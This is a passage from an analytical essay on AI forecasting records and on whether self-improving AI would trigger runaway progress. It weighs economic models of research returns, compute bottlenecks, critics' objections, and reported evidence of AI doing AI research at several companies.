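|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Second group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil interprets his own predictions generously. He counted his prediction that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. He also counted predictions that were a few years early as essentially correct, arguing that the book gave dates by decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to pin down.

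The volunteers' figures also have problems. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the ambitious half false and the trivial half true. Nobody has run the same test on other forecasters of the 1990s, so it is hard to say whether 42 per cent is a good score. Armstrong thought it was much better than chance and described Kurzweil as an acceptable forecaster who is very poor at assessing himself.

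The score fell from 42 per cent for predictions made ten years ahead to 24 per cent for those made twenty years ahead. Many of the worst failures for 2019 concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images. The volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, which is more a social forecast than a technological one. Kurzweil published his date of 2045 for the singularity forty years in advance, so even his better results for 2009 offer little support for it.

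### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes of the four main AI questions.

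| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four of these large errors, so they are not separate failures. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected that machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would capture at least thirty times as much in 2024 as they actually did, and that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper than it was.

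An analysis published by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found a similar split within AI. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems. But they overestimated growth in computing power and publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how fast such scores can rise. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. But the correction can't explain much of the rise.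 If 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no system could get credit for them, a score of 5 per cent on the whole set would mean about 9 per cent on the sound problems.

### A scenario that was too fast

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, forecast rapid progress and included numerical predictions that anyone could check within months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 had been about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario described.

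Their biggest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems. They had predicted a rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as they had predicted. They also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. But OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

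The 65 per cent figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so they averaged the categories to keep it from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 per cent. They also had trouble grading the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It grew at 1.04 times the pace their model had implied, but only 0.66 times the pace in their published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error.

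They judged most of the events they had described to be on schedule, although they admitted that some had been easy to predict. One clear exception was the race between AI companies. The scenario gave the leader a lead of three to nine months, but they estimated the real lead at two months or less.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. These dates are still very early, and they assume that progress on coding tests and company revenues provide some reliable evidence of how close superintelligence is.

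### How far to trust a forecast

Until human-level AI exists, a forecast of its arrival can be proven wrong only by being too early, so the failed predictions of Simon and Good do not show that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic. On the questions that already have answers, forecasters have made errors in both directions. Discounting every bold prediction because of Simon would have led to a large error about the Mathematical Olympiad, and shortening every forecast after that would have led to an error about SWE-bench. This record supports a wide range of dates on both sides of 2050 but gives little reason to move the middle of the range.

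The record also suggests that forecasts of measurable quantities deserve more trust than dates for loosely defined events. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that long-range forecasts are often too vague for anyone to judge, and Kurzweil's scores for 2009 show how much judgments of vague predictions can differ. In the 2022 tournament, a simple rule that extended the current trend did better than individual forecasters, but such a rule works only for quantities that can be measured.

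But a measurable forecast can still be badly wrong. Kurzweil's figure for what $1,000 of computing would do in 2020 and von Foerster's population formula both turned out more than two hundred times too high. Numerical forecasts are useful mainly because people can spot mistakes in them early. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. That forecast had failed by 1967, well before the end of the twenty years he gave machines to become capable of "any work", and its failure was a useful warning about the larger claim. Lifland and Kokotajlo could likewise adjust their dates after nine months, without waiting until 2027.

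A measurable forecast can also come true without the result people hoped would follow. Many early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. Kurzweil correctly predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world champion by 1998, but Deep Blue, the computer that won, could only play chess. Similarly, someone could predict future benchmark scores perfectly and still not know when machines will be able to do most people's jobs.

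Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning large amounts of ordinary work, from progress that needs a new insight. Project managers can estimate grind fairly well, but mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Trends may give a reasonable date for human-level AI if it needs only more computing power and steady improvement of present methods, but not if it needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

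We also can't settle the matter by trusting the forecasters with the best recent results. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about the dangers of the next hundred years, including those from AI. The most accurate forecasters disagreed about these dangers as much as everyone else did.

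## Would machines that improve themselves set off runaway progress?

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. If he was right, forecasters who extend present trends will badly underestimate progress after that point. The philosopher David Chalmers later set out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

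### Good's argument in steps

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
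3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. He thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, since people or machines might choose not to continue creating them.

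The argument's timescales are loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, or by 2040, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. Even if the argument is sound, it gives no particular support to a date of 2050.

He defends the first premise partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. For the second, he argues that people can usually improve the methods they use to build software, for example by giving a learning program a better learning rule or more training. One exception is copying a human brain on a computer, because a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original.

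The third premise contains Good's intelligence explosion. People build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one more intelligent than any that people could have built, and so on. This works only if every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, so that each gain makes the next at least as easy. Chalmers calls this the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

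If this assumption fails, machines can improve over infinitely many generations and still not become much more intelligent. Chalmers gives the example of a 10 per cent gain in intelligence that leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, these gains total only about 21 per cent.

Chalmers replies that small differences in ability can have large effects. Alan Turing was not vastly more intelligent than an average person, yet he helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. But this example doesn't show much about later improvements, because many of the basic ideas of computing had not yet been discovered when Turing worked. Chalmers also replies, more convincingly, that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If it held for a hundred steps of 10 per cent each, the total gain would be almost 14,000-fold.

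He also distinguishes intelligence from speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Once machines do the research, they finish the first two years' work in two years and double their speed. They then do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but in most fields of research, later discoveries take more work than early ones.

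### A simple model of the feedback

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses an equation that allows for this, based on work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

growth rate of S = θ × E^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed amount of computing power can do. E is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast problems get harder as software improves. If β is 1, the same researchers progress half as fast each time S doubles.

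Now suppose AI systems do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips, so E is proportional to S. The growth rate then varies as S^λ × S^(−β), or S^(λ − β). Better software increases the research workforce, which speeds up progress, but it also means the easier ideas have already been found, which slows progress down. As software improves, its growth rate rises if λ is greater than β and falls if λ is less than β.

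Suppose the first doubling takes one year. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take about 7.7 years in total (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + …). This is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity on a finite date. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. Software still improves without limit, but its growth rate keeps falling.

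| λ − β | Second doubling | Thousandfold gain (10 doublings) | Millionfold gain (20 doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | 12 months | 10 years | 20 years |
| −0.2 | 14 months | 20 years | 101 years |

The futures in the top and bottom rows look much alike at first, since their second doublings differ by only about four months. So it would be hard to tell from the first year or two of automated research whether a runaway had begun. The model also gives no date for when machines will be able to do all AI research, which could be 2030 or 2080. It only describes what happens after that.

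Yudkowsky's four-year calculation corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0, meaning that problems never get harder. A runaway can also happen when problems keep getting harder, provided that the workforce grows fast enough to make up for it.

### How fast do problems get harder?

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Progress runs away if r is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. If λ is 1, the top row of the table corresponds to an r of 1.25 and the bottom row to 0.83.

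In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found an r of about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, according to Epoch AI, which got 0.25 when it repeated the calculation. With λ at 1 and r at 0.32, the feedback would be so weak that each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. If the first took a year, the third would take 19 years.

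But AI research may not resemble the rest of the economy. Computer hardware researchers have also needed more and more effort to keep up the pace, yet the returns have been high. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites estimated returns of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, with the caveat that both may be too high. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out runaway progress unless they are getting harder to find faster than the workforce grows.

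Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. Forethought lists the central figures:

| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (testing whether logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

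Only the chess estimate comes from detailed data. It uses Stockfish, a chess program whose developers test every proposed change and estimate how much it improves play. Epoch AI converted each improvement into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research effort by the number of tests. The result was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is quite possible.

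For each of the other four, Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress over several years, and it measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers. The likely range for image recognition was 0.8 to 2.4. Some of the figures also measure the wrong kind of progress for this model. The image recognition figure measures progress in reducing the computing needed to train a system, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the computing needed to run each worker. Epoch AI concluded that the data were consistent with runaway progress in software alone but were not strong evidence for it.

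Forethought started from these estimates and became more optimistic about a runaway. It reasoned that combining better training with other improvements, such as ways to make models think faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two. Software also gives AI systems new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, which could double r again. These adjustments gave a best guess of between 1 and 4. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data came from years when computing power was growing, and progress might be harder with fixed hardware.

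The answer depends on these adjustments. If r is halved for fixed hardware but not raised for the other two reasons, the estimates for chess, linear programming, image recognition and reinforcement learning fall to between 0.4 and 0.8, and all four would imply that progress would fizzle out. Forethought's reasons for raising r are plausible, but the factors of two are judgements that have not been checked by measurement.

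In a later analysis, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found higher returns, with central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated the effect on the speed of progress in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* If r stayed that high and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half of full automation.

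The 22 people who signed that paper include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Ho and Whitfill were more critical, arguing that the debate rests on weak data and badly specified models and that AI companies should run experiments to settle it. The studies are also less independent of each other than they seem, because Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's report, helped write the 2026 paper.

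A different calculation suggests that the loop is still too weak. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when progress would keep speeding up without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. By their estimate, a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for this to happen. The actual figure has been about 9 per cent since companies introduced AI agents that write code, although it seems to be rising. They call the calculation rough, but it shows why Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, since machines could take over all AI research and still make slower and slower progress.

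### Would a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

In the simple model, research consists only of thinking. Real AI researchers also have to test their ideas, often by training large models, which takes a lot of computing power. If a company had a million automated researchers but no new chips, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

In 2025 the main dispute about a runaway driven by software alone became whether limited computing power would prevent it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the question in economic terms. Researchers and computing power are substitutes if more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, for instance because researchers design them better and drop poor ideas early. They are complements if every important idea eventually needs a large test. In that case, a laboratory with enough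 computing power for ten such tests a month could not run more by adding researchers.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and progress runs away if λ is greater than β, as in the simple model. If σ is below 1, the shortage of computing caps useful research effort. Progress can then run away only if β is negative, which means that problems get easier as software improves. But in that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from machines, and Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

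One estimate of σ is based on the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, the companies shifted their spending strongly towards computing. This gives a σ of 2.58, which means that computing and researchers are good substitutes and runaway progress is possible.

Whitfill and Wu then measured research computing instead by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies still shifted their spending towards experiments, which suggests they had no good alternative. This measure gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless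 without extra experiments.

The same companies' decisions therefore suggest either that a runaway is possible or that it is almost ruled out, depending on what counts as an experiment. The data can't settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of large experiments never changed, and that their second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

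Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of computing might not stop the loop. Better software reduces the computing that experiments need. If someone finds a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments of that size. Automated researchers could also remove errors before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on improvements that need little computing, such as better instructions for existing models.

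The argument that experiments will need less computing works only if small experiments show what will succeed at a large scale. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for experiments and for the largest models by the same proportion. By the time a laptop can train GPT-3, the best models will have advanced too, and the laptop experiment will be as small by comparison as it ever was.

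There is some evidence that small experiments can predict the results of larger ones. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But finding out which new designs are worth scaling up is a different problem from predicting how a known design will improve as it grows. In Whitfill and Wu's model, even a reliable way of learning from experiments a thousand times smaller would only raise the ceiling on progress. To remove it, machines would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether research needs larger experiments as models grow, and say that only more data can settle the matter.

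Other bottlenecks could also slow a runaway:

- *Training time.* The largest models can take three months or more to train. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, they could make a system ten times larger and still train it in a third of the time. This helps only as long as training can keep getting shorter.
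- *Data.* At the current pace, the supply of text on the internet will be too small to support progress after 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can produce their own training material by attempting problems and checking the answers. In biology, the check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.
- *Tasks that machines can't do.* If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can never become more than ten times as fast, even if machines do the other nine tenths instantly.

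Some models leave out these problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI can replace human researchers but explicitly sets aside shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

Companies would probably keep buying chips, which would make a runaway easier. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, and Epoch AI thinks faster growth is much more likely if both improve together. But chip factories and data centres take years to build, so a runaway that depended on them would be slower than one in software alone.

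### Can intelligence improve itself at all?

The objections so far are about how quickly the gains would run out once a machine could improve its own design. Other critics question the idea of self-improvement itself. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, collected several of their objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056, but thought that people might have to do much of the programming themselves, "painfully". Someone can therefore accept a mid-century date for superhuman machines and still reject the singularity.

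Walsh borrows Vernor Vinge's argument that faster chips will not make a limited machine intelligent, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good answer to anyone who expects intelligence to come from speed alone. It has less force against Good, whose argument starts with a machine that can already do the research. Speed would help such a machine, as a competent engineer who worked ten times as fast would get more done.

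Walsh also asks why human intelligence should be a tipping point, when it is only one point on a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards. He thinks it is circular to assume that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the process. That is true of the bare argument, but the human level matters in practice because people do AI research now, and a machine as good as they are could be copied. Chan and colleagues estimate that if such systems cost about as much to run as today's, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands of researchers.

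The effective size of that workforce depends heavily on how long the systems must think to match an expert. Forethought notes that the first systems able to do all AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do only as much as a few thousand people, and full automation would at first make little difference to the pace of research.

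Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against runaway progress is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to learn how to learn. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition but had not improved itself, and every advance in the method had come from human researchers. Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has since found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent. This shows that a machine can contribute to its own improvement, but a 1 per cent gain is far from runaway progress.

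In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that intelligence depends on its environment, not on the brain alone. In his view, people get most of their abilities from a body, a culture and the tools and knowledge that others have left them, so a better brain would not achieve much by itself.

Chollet's objection is a serious one to the idea that a lone machine could think its way to omnipotence. It is weaker against AI research, where the environment consists mostly of code, data and computers, and an AI system can change a program, run it and see within hours whether it works. There, the objection largely reduces to the dispute about computing power, because AI research tests its ideas through experiments run on computers. The objection remains mostly as strong in medicine and engineering, where people have to wait to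 see whether patients recover or bridges stand.

### How strong is the case from diminishing returns?

Walsh gives a simple argument from diminishing returns. If each generation of machines improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence can keep improving forever without more than doubling. He also cites Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that understanding gets harder as it gets deeper.

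The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection further in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that diminishing returns are normal in research, so people who expect machines to avoid them through many rounds of improvement need strong evidence. Good argued only that this was plausible, and Chalmers's comparison with Turing is not much better.

Defenders of a runaway can reply that their models already include diminishing returns. With r at 1.25, problems get harder with every doubling, yet progress still speeds up because the workforce grows faster. This rebuts the claim that diminishing returns make a runaway impossible, but Thorstad's point about evidence still stands. A runaway requires r to stay above 1 throughout the period, and all the estimates come from a few years of research by people, so they can't show what r will be after machines have made software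 a thousand times better. Forethought itself expects r to fall eventually, since there must be some limit to what software can achieve on a fixed number of chips.

I think Thorstad is right that the burden of proof lies with those who predict a long runaway. But the estimates for software are close to 1, some above and some below, so it would also be a mistake to assume by default that progress will fizzle out.

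### A runaway with a limit

Chalmers accepts that physical limits rule out infinite intelligence. Walsh adds limits from computational complexity, the study of how much work different problems take. Suppose the work needed to find the best delivery route doubles with every extra stop. A computer a thousand times as powerful can handle only ten more stops, and one a million times as powerful can handle only twenty more. Some problems are undecidable, meaning no program of the ordinary kind can solve every case, however fast the computer is.

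Walsh admits that programs often find good solutions to such problems without finding the best ones, although he thinks there are limits to that too. But people face the same limits, and a machine that can't find the best route may still find a much better one than any human planner. Complexity could stop runaway progress early only if the search for better AI designs were also one of these problems, in which case the estimates of r would be low.

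These limits are therefore objections only to an unlimited runaway, whereas low returns and a shortage of experiments could stop progress from speeding up at all. The difference matters for the claim that people will be unable to compete, since a runaway that stops can still leave them far behind.

How far people would fall behind machines depends on where the limit of intelligence is. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had just reached it. Forethought similarly argues that humans are the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, which is no reason to think they are the most intelligent possible. It also expects the first fully automated AI researchers to need far more computing to train than a human brain uses while growing up. If so, there should be room to make them much more efficient. Walsh replies that we have no reason to think the limit is necessarily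 far above us, and he is right that none of these arguments shows how far above us it is.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates runaway software progress with fixed computing power. It assumes that efficiency can rise by a factor of between a million and ten million billion before software reaches its limits. In the simple model with λ − β at 0.2, the smaller gain takes 7.2 years and the larger one 7.7. The assumed limit therefore greatly affects the total gain but has little effect on how long the runaway lasts.

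Progress could also be very fast without any runaway. In one of Forethought's examples, r is only 0.7, but the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although each doubling is slower than the last, software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year, so people would still have little time to adapt.

Runaway progress may also be limited to some abilities. Chalmers notes that programming skill could grow explosively without an equal rise in the ability to solve scientific or social problems. Cunningham and colleagues similarly separate "narrow" skill at improving AI from the "broad" abilities that matter to the wider economy. Chalmers hoped that a machine that was very good at design could create systems with the missing abilities. It might, but if those abilities depend on experience with patients, customers or physical materials,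 the new systems would still need time to gain it.

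## Is AI already improving itself in the way the theory requires?

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the Relentless podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Other people expect it in 2045 or 2050. Whether he is right depends on what he means by the word and on how much today's AI systems contribute to building better ones.

### Who says that the singularity has begun?

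In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and people get used to each new wonder before the next arrives. His main evidence was that scientists said AI had made them two or three times more productive, and that AI researchers could use the same tools to speed up their own work. He admitted that this differed from a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the industry's name for Good's loop, in which machines design better machines.

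Altman also described progress as an exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so someone in 1950 could have said the same, and the description gives no reason to think that anything special began in 2025. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) points out that Altman's gradual view lets people treat every new ability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. This makes the claim very hard to prove wrong.

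Elon Musk said in January 2026, on Peter Diamandis's Moonshots podcast, that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called a point of no return. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported the remark together with the news that his company xAI had just raised $20 billion. By the end of the month he was speaking of "just the very early stages of the singularity" in response to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages to one another (Fortune, 2026). His record on such dates is poor. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it failed to arrive (Electrek, 2026), so he was still waiting for AGI when he announced the singularity.

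Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He explained in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". In June he told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people would recognise the foothills in ten years. If the singularity is simply the present era, we are in it whether or not AI progress is runaway.

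In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a probability of at least 60 per cent that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect this to happen in 2026. In September, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed the paper by Chan and colleagues on what would follow *if* automated research set off an intelligence explosion. The paper's position is more cautious than the one OpenAI's chief executive had taken on the podcast.

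In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, cognitive scientist and long-standing industry critic Gary Marcus complains that, as far as he knows, none of these executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that none fits. People can still switch the systems off, they have not merged with AI as Kurzweil expects, and no machine far surpasses people at everything, as Good's definition requires. Marcus also points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and are now hiring again.

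These objections work well against the claim that the singularity has fully arrived, but less well against the claim that it has begun, because runaway self-improvement could start inside a few laboratories long before it changed employment. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* makes a similar point about how slowly companies and governments would adapt. To test Altman's claim, we have to look at the self-improvement loop.

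### Can a model that never changes be part of a loop?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, argue in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that today's AI cannot make itself smarter. A language model's parameters stop changing when its training ends, so it learns nothing lasting from the work it does. Building a smarter model requires another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialist chips and people to start it.

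Individual models don't change themselves, but Good's argument only requires a machine that can design a better one. A model with fixed parameters can write training code, produce training examples and run experiments for its successor, and the successor can then do the same. Evolution works in a similar way, since an animal keeps the genes it was born with but its offspring have different ones. Fixed parameters slow this process, because each round has to wait for a training run, but they don't prevent it.

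A small version of such a loop already exists. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Jeff Clune and a team at the Japanese company Sakana AI, consists of a fixed language model and the program that directs it. As Kahn (2025) describes in *Past the event horizon?*, the system reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding test, makes one change to its program and takes the test again. It keeps an archive of working versions, including some that did worse than the versions they came from, so that it can return to them if a promising line stops improving. After 80 generations, its score on SWE-bench had risen from 20 to 50 per cent.

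The improved program also worked with other language models, so the system had found some generally useful methods. But the underlying model never improved, and people had chosen the test that defined success. A rise from 20 to 50 per cent also does not show that each improvement made the next one easier, which runaway improvement requires.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and had saved its researchers several weeks. This is closer to the loop in the theory, although a runaway requires models that help to build models better than themselves.

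Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people start and direct every round. Its importance depends on how much human work each round needs. An engineer who only had to press a button once per model would barely slow the process, but the pace depends on people if they have to choose the ideas and judge the results. Axios reports that people still select the research goals, validate the results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

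They also argue that it makes no sense to ask whether machines are more intelligent than people, because AI far exceeds us at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. That is a good reason to distrust claims about a single moment when machines overtake us, but it does not rule out the self-improvement loop, which requires only that machines be good at AI research.

### How much AI research do machines do?

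Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published some useful evidence, but each company chose what to measure, and outsiders can't easily check the results.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The increase is very large for six months, but Claude's share can rise without it taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose people led 99 projects in February and Claude led one. If people still led 99 in August and Claude led 35, its share would be 26 per cent, although people were doing as much as before. The extra projects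 might be valuable, or they might be ones nobody had previously thought worth the effort.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that works on clearly specified tasks assigned by people, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

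By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the human total. OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as a workday, so 3.1 workdays is about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night for each researcher at work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The hours an agent spends on a failed idea also count towards the total.

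OpenAI reports that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged the results, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level research planning made up a tiny part of the agents' output. On these figures, the agents work mostly on the middle of the research process, while people decide what to attempt and what to do with the results.

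Tests with automatic scores show faster improvement. Anthropic asks its models to make the training code for a small language model run as fast as possible. According to Clark, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. However, every model starts from the same unimproved code, so these gains don't build on one another. Engineers have also put a lot of work into optimizing the code that trains the largest models, so there is less room to speed it up.

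PostTrainBench measures how well agents can turn a basic language model into a useful one. In April 2026 the best agents scored between 25 and 28 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the versions made by human teams. This test is closer to what a self-improving system would have to do, although the models are small.

### What happens when the question is open-ended?

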